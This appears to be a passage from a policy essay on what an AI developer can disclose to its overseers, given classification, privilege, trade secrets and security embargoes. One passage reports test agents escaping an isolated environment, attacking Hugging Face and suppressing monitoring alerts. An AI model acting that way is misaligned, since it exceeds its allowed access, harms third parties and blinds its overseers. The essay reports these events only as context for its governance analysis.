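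After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could receive, and kept other information classified. Anthropic used the list to build a filter and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. The NNSA then checked whether the filter had labelled them correctly. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations and the NNSA didn't have to reveal its secrets.

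A trustee could learn a fair amount from the published results. The filter caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, so nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been concerning. Very few real conversations are concerning, so false alarms matter much more in practice, and Anthropic found that the filter wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. But a trustee without access to the secret material couldn't tell whether the NNSA had left an important warning sign off the list because it was too sensitive to share.

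Anthropic says its policy and safeguards teams used the list and doesn't mention its directors or trustees. If the list was unclassified, the directors and trustees could probably have read it too, subject to any conditions the NNSA set. If receiving the list required a clearance, a trustee without one could not have read it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests for a wider range of dangers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments, often on models with reduced safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so all the major US developers now take part. CAISI says one purpose is to improve products,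 so developers must at least learn which weaknesses to fix.

Outsiders have since learned less, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts. Senator Budd raised reports of this with two White House officials in a letter released by his office (2026). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still wasn't publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). An unpublished assessment isn't necessarily classified, and a developer that receives an unclassified one can show it to its board unless its agreement with the government forbids this.

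In Britain the AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, also tests models before release and tells developers about weaknesses it finds. It works with the defence ministry's research laboratory and other parts of government. If the institute classified part of a result, British vetting rules would determine who could read that part, and the London trustee might be easier to clear than her American colleagues.

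### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ordered several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

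The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention directors or trustees. A developer might learn only that its model is covered. Even the threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified.

The order expressly doesn't authorise the government to require a licence for a new model, so the company still decides whether to release it, even if the NSA finds something alarming. Its directors may then have the final say without being allowed to know what the NSA found.

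The detailed rules for the voluntary reviews are secret too, even though they aren't classified. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, described high-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access during the 30 days. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies saw the final version at a meeting where they couldn't scan or photograph it. A director who asked to read it might therefore have to rely on an employee's memory of it. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

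### How defence contractors exclude directors

A developer that wants to hold classified results itself would normally have to join the system for defence contractors. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) set out the system's current rules, in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The company needs a clearance, and some of its managers need personal clearances at the same level.

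eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the government's online text of the relevant section, requires clearances for the senior management official, the head of security and the person who runs the programme against insider threats. One person can hold more than one of these posts. The senior management official must stay fully informed about the company's classified work and can't delegate responsibility for it.

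The company must also list anyone else who holds a majority interest or can influence its management, even indirectly. The government then either requires that person to have a clearance or lets the company formally exclude them. To exclude a director, the board adopts a resolution affirming two things about him:

- He will not need or have access to any classified information given to the company, and the company can effectively keep it from him.
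- His position doesn't enable him to harm the company's policies or practices in carrying out classified contracts.

A narrower version excludes a person from only Secret or Top Secret information.

Trustees can be excluded in the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel rule for the companies it regulates, *§ 95.18 Key personnel*, expressly covers "trustees (designated by name)". Part 117 doesn't mention a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but people who choose a majority of the directors have at least indirect influence over management, so the government would probably want them on the list.

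### Why exclusion suits a safety overseer badly

Exclusion works well enough for a company that makes radar parts. The secret belongs to the customer, and an uncleared director can judge whether the company is profitable, honest and on schedule without knowing the radar's range.

An AI developer's overseer may need to know about a danger that the company's product poses to other people. If the government has found that the model can break into power stations, that finding is central to her work, yet a board that adopts the standard resolution would affirm that she doesn't need to see it. The resolution's second part is also hard to affirm about a trustee who can replace the directors, since new directors could change how the company does its classified work.

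The argument for excluding a director who lacks a clearance is that the exclusion covers only classified information disclosed to the company. The developer's own tests, its staff's objections and its evaluators' reports usually remain unclassified, and the director keeps the right to see them. He might miss little in biology and cybersecurity, where developers and private evaluators can run good tests. He would miss much more on nuclear topics, because hardly anyone outside the government can judge a model's answers.

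Keeping a classified government test result from an overseer is therefore tolerable if the result confirms what the company has already found, but dangerous if it differs. The overseer can't know which is the case unless someone is allowed to tell her.

### Clearing some of the overseers

The most direct remedy is to get clearances for one or two overseers. An agency or a cleared company has to sponsor each of them, and the investigation often takes months. A developer's own background check can't replace a clearance. The US government generally clears only US citizens. In rare cases it gives a non-citizen a limited authorisation, which doesn't cover Top Secret information or Restricted Data.

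Clearances also give the government some control over who can oversee the company. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely second-guess a denial. This matters when the government and the developer are in conflict. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A trustee who supported that refusal might worry that her clearance would not be renewed.

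If several directors have clearances, the board can form them into a committee. Part 117 already requires many defence contractors under foreign ownership to have a Government Security Committee, made up of cleared directors, which oversees the protection of classified and export-controlled information. An AI developer could have such a committee read government test results, although judging whether a model is safe is much harder than checking that a company follows security rules.

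The main objection is that the cleared members can't explain their votes to the others. Suppose three of a board's nine directors read a classified report and vote to delay a release. The other six can follow them without knowing why, or outvote them based on the unclassified evidence, but a board isn't supposed to make decisions in either of these ways.

The cleared members may not be able to get advice either. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a secret briefing on the NSA's surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult his staff. A cleared director with a background in finance would have the same difficulty evaluating a report on malware.

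A board can reduce the first problem by giving the committee the power to delay a release, so that its members don't have to persuade anyone. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, and section 141(e) protects directors who rely on a committee in good faith. The developer could reduce the second problem by having a cleared specialist advise the committee. The remaining directors still couldn't check whether the committee had judged well, so it should include at least one person willing to oppose the chief executive.

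### Summaries and bare conclusions

Overseers without clearances can read an unclassified summary, but the developer can't always write one. Anyone who summarises classified information must copy its markings into the new document, so a cleared employee can pass on only the portions the government marked unclassified. The White House's 2009 order requires officials, whenever practicable, to put classified passages in a separate addendum or produce an unclassified version. The NNSA did something similar when it wrote its list for Anthropic.

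The reader of a summary can't see what the agency left out or why. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment, and it encourages people who hold classified information to challenge improper classification. An uncleared trustee can't bring such a challenge because she doesn't hold the information. A cleared colleague could bring it for her, and this may be one of the best reasons to have a colleague with a clearance.

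When even a summary would reveal too much, the agency could tell the board only whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the developer had made the changes the testers asked for. This would prevent executives from using classification to hide a bad result. But the directors would have to take the agency's conclusion on trust, and the Associated Press reported that critics feared the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry.

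The developer and the agency should agree on the form of the statement before the test. If the agency issues a statement only when it has no concerns, its silence about a later model will reveal that it has some, so it may prefer never to issue one. The agency could avoid this by answering the same two questions about every model, provided the answers aren't classified.

The most effective pair of these remedies would be a government conclusion shared with the whole board and a small cleared committee with the power to delay a release. Uncleared directors would learn from the conclusion that there is a problem, and the committee could act on the details.

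### The cleared trustee and the London trustee

Neither finding in the example case is classified, so the cleared trustee's clearance doesn't affect what she or the London trustee can see.

Suppose instead that the developer asks a government laboratory to check the pathogen finding, and the laboratory classifies its report as Secret. The cleared trustee meets the first condition for access, but she still has to convince the government that she needs the report for her work as a trustee. That is harder if the laboratory will provide an unclassified conclusion. She would also have to read the report in an approved place, and the developer may not have one. The London trustee can't read it unless the US government agrees to release it to her.

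If the cleared trustee wanted to remove a director because of the report, she could tell the London trustee how she meant to vote but perhaps not why. The London trustee shouldn't simply vote the same way. She could ask for the laboratory's conclusion, compare it with the developer's own scores, and ask the director, in unclassified terms, what he did after learning of the result.

She could also ask the developer to have the evaluator test for the same danger independently, once any export licence is in place. The new result would normally be unclassified as long as nobody used the secret report to design the test. This wouldn't work for a nuclear finding, because an independent test might itself produce Restricted Data.

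## Privilege, trade secrets and litigation as reasons to withhold

A developer's lawyers may object to sharing a finding even if it is unclassified, free of export controls and harmless to disclose, because the disclosure could help someone sue the company. In a US lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Two rules let a company refuse some of these demands, and a separate body of law protects its commercial secrets.

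Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't cover the facts they discuss, so an engineer can't make a test result privileged by copying a lawyer on an email.

Work-product protection covers material that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can still obtain the facts in it if it shows that it substantially needs them and cannot reasonably get them elsewhere. Courts protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories more strongly.

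A trade secret is information, such as a training method, that is commercially valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who improperly acquires or discloses it.

What happens to each protection depends on who reads the document.

| | Director | Trustee or evaluator who has promised confidentiality | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
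| Attorney-client privilege | Usually survives | Usually lost | Lost |
| Work-product protection | Usually survives | Usually survives, unless the reader is a likely opponent in court | Usually lost |
| Trade secret | Survives | Survives | Lost |

### Why a trustee is in a different position from a director

A company can normally show its lawyers' advice to a director because, as *Kalisman* held, those lawyers act for the directors too. A trustee is usually an outsider for this purpose, even if she can remove the directors, and so is an evaluator, even one who works in the developer's office. A client who voluntarily shows privileged advice to an outsider generally waives the privilege, and an opponent in court can then ask for the document. Reuters reports that Anthropic gives METR's staff broad access but keeps legally privileged information from them, and the risk of waiver is probably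 the reason.

Courts let separate clients share privileged papers without losing privilege if they are pursuing a joint legal strategy, but wanting the same outcome isn't enough. A developer and its trustees may both want a safe release and still lack the common legal interest needed to protect a memo they share. If someone sued them both, they could agree on a joint defence and exchange papers through their lawyers.

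Privilege can also cover an expert who helps a lawyer give legal advice. If the developer's lawyers hired the adviser in the example case to explain the virology to them, those conversations might be privileged. But the adviser's task is to give the developer an opinion on its risk analysis, and the developer would want that opinion even if it had no lawyers.

Work-product protection is harder to lose. A paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, explains that a company waives it by disclosing the material to an adversary in litigation, and that the waiver often doesn't extend to other documents on the same subject. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is not usually an adversary. A trustee might become an adversary if her trust were about to sue the company.

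### Showing privileged papers to only one outsider

A company might hope to show privileged documents to one outsider and still withhold them from everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit allowed this in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a law firm's report on suspected bribery, and a company that was suing Diversified then asked for the report. The court found "only a limited waiver" because Diversified had disclosed the report in a separate, nonpublic investigation (quoted in New York Legal Ethics, *SEC & Limited Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege*). The judges feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

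Most federal appeals courts have since rejected the idea, though the law firm Skadden (2017) notes that the rejection isn't universal. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected it in a dispute over Superman. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, was working with the heirs of Superman's creators when a former employee took some of his documents and sent them to D.C. Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate. They promised not to pass the documents to anyone outside government unless a law or court required it, and he gave them unredacted copies. D.C. Comics, which was suing him, argued that he had waived any privilege by giving prosecutors the documents.

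The court agreed. O'Scannlain (2012) wrote in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* that privilege is meant to make clients frank with their lawyers, and that selective waiver only encourages them to hand papers to the government. The fear behind *Diversified*, that companies would be deterred from hiring outside investigators without this protection, had also proved groundless, since they kept hiring them. Congress had repeatedly declined to create that protection. The prosecutors' promise made no difference, because it came after the legal advice and so can't have encouraged anyone to speak frankly when seeking that advice.

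If a written promise from federal prosecutors doesn't preserve privilege, a trustee's confidentiality agreement probably won't either. *Diversified* would be little help even in the Eighth Circuit, because it concerned disclosure to a government agency. Congress already lets banks show privileged papers to their federal supervisors without waiving the privilege against anyone else, and it could pass a similar law for approved AI evaluators.

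Even without such a law, the developer can tell the trustees what happened in its tests. The law firm McGuireWoods points out that disclosing historical facts doesn't waive privilege or work-product protection, and suggests that companies speaking to the government limit themselves to facts if they want to avoid a broad waiver. A developer could likewise tell its overseers what the model did, which safeguards failed and what staff have done since, and leave out its lawyers' views on who might sue.

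### The Capital One report

Showing a report to many people can also be evidence that it was never work product. Capital One, an American bank, already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant when it discovered a data breach in July 2019. The bank's outside lawyers then signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would investigate and report to them. The bank paid Mandiant first from the existing retainer and then directly, and later relabelled the cost as a legal expense, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

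Mandiant finished its report that September, and the lawyers passed it to the bank's legal department and board. About fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm also received it. When customers who were suing the bank asked for the report, Capital One claimed it was work product.

The court applied a two-part test, which LexBlog sets out. The company must have faced a real prospect of litigation when the investigator did the work, and the report must be one that wouldn't have existed in similar form without that prospect. Capital One failed the second part. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that the court treated the wide distribution as evidence that the bank had wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons, not necessarily as a waiver. A district judge upheld the order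 on 25 June 2020, a decision summarised in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

An AI developer would find it even harder to claim that its pre-release tests were work product. Developers test new models because they have to decide whether to release them, and the large ones have published policies that commit them to testing. The pathogen finding in the example case would exist in the same form without any threat of a lawsuit, whether or not the report had a lawyer's name at the top.

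Other courts have been more favourable to companies. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* contrasts the Capital One ruling with cases involving Kellogg Brown & Root, a military contractor, and Experian, a credit bureau. Those judges accepted that an investigation with other purposes can still be protected if legal advice or preparing for litigation was a key reason for it. A developer might therefore be able to keep a mixed-purpose report secret, depending on the judge.

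Capital One complained that the order left companies with no workable way to investigate a breach. The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson quotes the judge's reply that the bank could have used different vendors, scopes of work or investigation teams to separate the two kinds of work. An AI developer would likewise be safer writing two documents. Its technical staff could write an ordinary safety report for all its overseers, without claiming privilege for it, and its lawyers could then write separate advice on liability for the board.

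If a company doesn't claim privilege over its safety report, an opponent in court may one day read it. I think that risk is worth accepting, because the claim would probably fail anyway, and making it would mean keeping the report from trustees and evaluators in the meantime.

### Trade secrets support conditions on sharing

Companies routinely share trade secrets with suppliers and customers without losing legal protection for them. The owner has to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and a confidentiality agreement is one of the most common. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. An overseer who signs a confidentiality agreement has that obligation.

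An owner can still lose trade secret protection if its confidentiality agreement is badly written or carelessly followed. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the contract required Convolve to confirm in writing that anything it had disclosed orally was confidential. Convolve didn't do this for some disclosures to the disk-drive maker Seagate, and a federal appeals court held that it had lost protection for them. Some courts have also refused to protect a secret after the recipient's duty of confidentiality expired. A developer should therefore mark what it shows to an overseer as confidential and make the overseer's duty last as long as the information remains secret.

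These concerns are reasons to put conditions on disclosure, but they seldom justify refusing it. The exception is when a reader is likely to use the information for a competitor, because suing her afterwards might not repair the damage. A developer could also fairly leave out training details that have no bearing on the risk.

A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions. Model architecture, the design of the network, is off limits even to METR. An evaluator might well need some architectural details to work out whether a monitoring system captures everything a model does.

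A dangerous-capability finding isn't always a trade secret. A competitor might profit from seeing the questions in a well-designed test, but it would probably gain less commercially from learning that two employees wanted to delay the release. Information doesn't become a trade secret merely because customers would leave if they knew it.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives individuals immunity from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. A company must mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. If it doesn't, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from someone it failed to tell.

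The evaluator could therefore take evidence of a suspected crime to a lawyer without first asking the developer. She couldn't rely on the immunity to tell a journalist, or to report a release that was reckless but legal. It protects her only from trade-secret claims, so she would still have to obey export and classification rules. It also covers disclosures to American officials but doesn't mention British ones, which matters for the London trustee.

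### When a safety finding becomes evidence

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of what worries a developer's lawyers, because the state used the company's own publications against it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he used OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published a month later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

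The suit also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little, which counts against reading it as a reason to write less. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint contrasts that figure with the 27 incidents the company had reported publicly, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

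No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and that the company had published detailed reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

Other recent lawsuits show how much of a developer's internal record can come out, though they weren't about capability tests. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company went to trial in 2026. OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, but the jury saw emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Evidence from one case can also end up in another. Weld's *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that a court ordered OpenAI to give testimony by three executives in Musk's case to authors and news organisations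 suing it over copyright.

Privilege protected OpenAI on one point in the copyright litigation. Law360's *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says* reports that a judge set aside an order that would have made the company's in-house lawyers share their internal messages about deleted training data.

The company had less success withholding its users' conversations. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that the judge took users' privacy seriously but thought three safeguards were enough: a small sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which restricts who can read evidence and what they can do with it. A company could lose a discovery dispute over a pathogen transcript without the transcript becoming public, because a judge could restrict it much more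 tightly, for instance by letting only a few lawyers and experts read it.

A developer that fears discovery in litigation may tell its staff not to put alarming conclusions in writing, or have its lawyers commission the tests and then claim privilege over the results. It has few other legal protections. According to guidance from the Association of Corporate Counsel, courts don't broadly recognise a privilege for a company's candid self-criticism.

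Both tactics leave overseers worse informed, because a trustee can't read a warning that nobody wrote down and probably can't read one that the company has put in a lawyer's file. They can also hurt the company, since a written record of careful tests is some of the best evidence it could offer in its own defence. Once it expects a lawsuit, it also has a legal duty to preserve relevant documents. Tobacco companies had their lawyers direct some research into smoking and health, partly so they could call it privileged. In 1998 a Minnesota court found that they had abused the privilege and ordered them to hand over tens of thousands of documents.

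Withholding the report from overseers gives the developer only partial protection. If the report isn't privileged, an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it from the company whether or not a trustee has read it. Sharing does create new records that the opponent can also subpoena, such as the evaluator's notes, but those notes will matter most if they contradict what the company has said.

### Anthropic's rule for reviewers

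Anthropic's policy is not to cut a passage from a formal reviewer's copy merely because it is sensitive, except where it must do so to maintain its legal rights. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of information whose disclosure would endanger the company's "legal right to treat it as confidential", and says this would be uncommon.

The exception fits privileged advice better than trade secrets, because showing privileged advice to a reviewer could end the privilege. Under the policy, reviewers will have a duty not to disclose confidential information, so Anthropic could normally show them a trade secret without losing its rights in it. If the company cut many passages on this ground, a reviewer would have good reason to ask which legal right disclosing each one would endanger.

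### Would the company still withhold it if nobody could sue?

An overseer can test a legal objection by asking whether the developer would still withhold the passage if no lawsuit were possible. If it would, the developer has another reason, which it should state and defend. If it wouldn't, the developer should have to show that the passage is legal advice or preparation for a case. If it can't, it is withholding the passage only because it would look bad in court.

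Suppose the report on the pathogen finding in the example case contains these three sentences:

1. "At the fourth step, the model corrected the tester's method as follows", with the correction in full.
2. "Two members of the biology team think that our tests understate the danger and want to delay the release by a month."
3. "Our outside lawyers think that a court would probably find us negligent if we released the model with the present filters."

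The developer would withhold the first sentence from most people even if it weren't privileged and nobody could sue, because the correction might help an attacker. The evaluator should read the sentence after the developer has dealt with any export controls, but the others don't need it.

Apart from the threat of a lawsuit, the developer has no good reason to keep the second sentence from the director or the trustees. A plaintiff would want to show it to a jury, but it almost certainly isn't privileged, because it is a scientific opinion from staff doing their ordinary work. The director and both trustees should see it, as should the adviser and the evaluator, since it bears directly on the analysis and tests they have to assess.

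The third sentence is legal advice, and the developer has a sound reason to show it only to the director. Giving the trustees even a summary of the lawyers' opinion could waive the privilege, so the developer should tell them only the facts behind it, which are how often the filters failed and whether the company plans to strengthen them before the release. The trustees could take those facts to their own lawyer, and they would hold the privilege over that lawyer's advice.

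## Embargoes on unpatched security flaws

A company is free to reveal its own trade secrets, but an unpatched flaw in someone else's software puts that software's maker and users at risk. Whoever finds such a flaw normally reports it privately to the maker and agrees to keep it secret while the maker prepares a fix. This agreement is called an embargo, and the developer in the example case might cite one as a reason not to tell its overseers anything about the flaw.

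That flaw is a zero-day, meaning that attackers could use it before any fix exists. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to prepare. (Some people use the term only for flaws that the maker doesn't know about.)

### From report to publication

CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the usual practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such cases since 1988. CERT/CC divides the process into six phases:

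1. **Discovery.** Someone finds the flaw.
2. **Report.** The finder tells the maker, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. **Confirmation.** The maker checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. **Fix.** The maker develops and tests a patch or a workaround.
5. **Publication.** The public learns about the flaw and the fix.
6. **Deployment.** Users install the fix.

The embargo normally runs from the report to publication. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2020) contains guidance for makers on receiving reports, releasing fixes and setting embargo periods.

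A maker could leave a report unanswered for years, so many finders set a deadline. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix (Google Project Zero, 2019).

An embargo works well when one finder deals with one maker. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), which covered Meltdown and Spectre, the then manager of vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC told the US Senate that it is much harder when many companies have to fix the same flaw.

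### Whom to tell early about Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were design flaws in computer processors that could let a program read memory that should have been off limits, including passwords. The risk was greatest on cloud computers that many customers share. Researchers reported the flaws in June 2017. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the affected companies, and extended it far beyond 90 days because the fixes were complicated. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but did so on 3 January, because outsiders had noticed operating system developers preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw.

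Before the Meltdown and Spectre flaws became public, Intel told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018), relying on a Wall Street Journal report, raised the possibility that parts of the Chinese government had learned of the flaws first. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* reports that staff at the Department of Homeland Security found out from the news, and that the White House's top cybersecurity official said the NSA hadn't known either. Intel said it saw no need to tell the authorities because hackers hadn't exploited the flaws, according to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*. Of the companies that senators questioned, only IBM reported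 contacting the US government before the flaws became public (MeriTalk, 2018).

Intel's choice is defensible. CERT/CC's general advice is to tell the people who can fix the flaw first, then the companies that build on their products, and only rarely anyone else. Computer makers and cloud providers have patches to install, which intelligence agencies mostly don't. Telling governments would also require Intel to decide which ones to tell, which is awkward because it sells chips nearly everywhere.

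But government agencies and operators of critical systems had to give advice or make decisions as soon as the news broke, and they were not ready. Manion testified that organisations spent much effort working out what the flaws meant, which sometimes took time away from more urgent problems. Some of the hurried fixes also caused trouble, including a set of Windows updates that stopped certain computers from starting. The chairmen of the two congressional committees involved complained that companies which must test patches at length had not received timely notice (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

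Manion still called the process reasonably successful, but thought that the companies had worried too much about early publication and told too few people, fewer than CERT/CC usually tells. He knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That record comes from the coordinator itself, and most of those cases were less valuable to a thief than Meltdown, but it is still better evidence than a general fear that any extra reader will leak.

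### Three kinds of flaw at an AI company

AI developers use the language of embargoes for several different problems. The table separates them by who can properly ask for silence.

| Flaw | Who controls the secret | When the embargo should end | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own systems | The developer, and any outsider who found the flaw | When the developer has fixed it | Make sure that the developer fixes it |
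| In the model's safeguards | The developer, and other developers whose models share the weakness | On a date the developer sets, because there may be no complete fix | Test the repair, or delay the release |
| In other people's software, found by the model | Mainly the maker of that software | When users have had time to install a fix, or when a deadline passes | Check that the developer reported it, and take it into account in the release decision |

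A developer that runs its own servers can often repair them without asking users to install anything. It also needs nobody else's permission to tell its overseers about a flaw. Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws, and the company asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may. This rule does not stop Anthropic from informing its own board.

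Overseers who wait for such flaws to be published may never hear about them. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't reserve entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, for problems on its own servers.

### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

A weakness in a safeguard is harder to embargo because the developer may only be able to make attacks succeed less often. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5, for example, didn't block the reported technique every time. If a developer must keep a weakness secret until it is gone, the secrecy could be permanent. The developer should instead set a date to review the secrecy, and tell its overseers how often the technique worked before and after the repair.

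Overseers can also help more with this kind of flaw than with the others. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards and switched off selected protections so that testers could find weaknesses more efficiently. An evaluator can check whether a repair works on requests that the developer didn't think of, and a board can hold back the model until the repair works.

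The established disclosure system wasn't built for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. OpenAI excludes them from its policy on CVE entries. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a coordination centre to pass reports to every developer affected. The centre matters because a technique that works on one company's model may work on another's, and the person who discovers it may not know whom to tell.

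Developers have since adopted some of this. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* describes OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. One company's bounty doesn't solve the problem of flaws that several companies share, but members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. If a developer can describe a weakness to its competitors under such an agreement, it will struggle to justify keeping the weakness's existence from its own trustees.

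### Thousands of flaws at once

Until recently, finding serious flaws was slow, skilled work, which kept the number of embargoes manageable. That changed with Project Glasswing, under which about 50 partners began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

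Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, according to its public dashboard, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of the models' 37,966 candidate flaws and judged 94% of those they reviewed to be real.

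The share of flaws patched is low partly because Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days earlier, and partly because too few people were available to write fixes. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, instead encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without checking each one first.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, in its March 2026 version, sets these default periods:

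| Situation | Anthropic's target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | Share details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever is sooner |
| Maker close to a fix at 90 days | Up to 14 more days on request |
| Patch available | Usually wait 45 days before publishing full technical details |
| Critical flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days for a fix or workaround, with up to 7 more on request |

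Anthropic reserves the right to depart from these periods. In June the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and that the policy contradicted itself. Some of the confusion may come from the difference between outlining a flaw when the patch appears and publishing full technical details 45 days later.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed embargo period. It keeps reports private by default and usually delays publication until the software's maker agrees, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks or a maker who doesn't respond. This may suit a maker who is an overworked volunteer, but an overseer can't tell from the policy when an embargo will end and has to ask.

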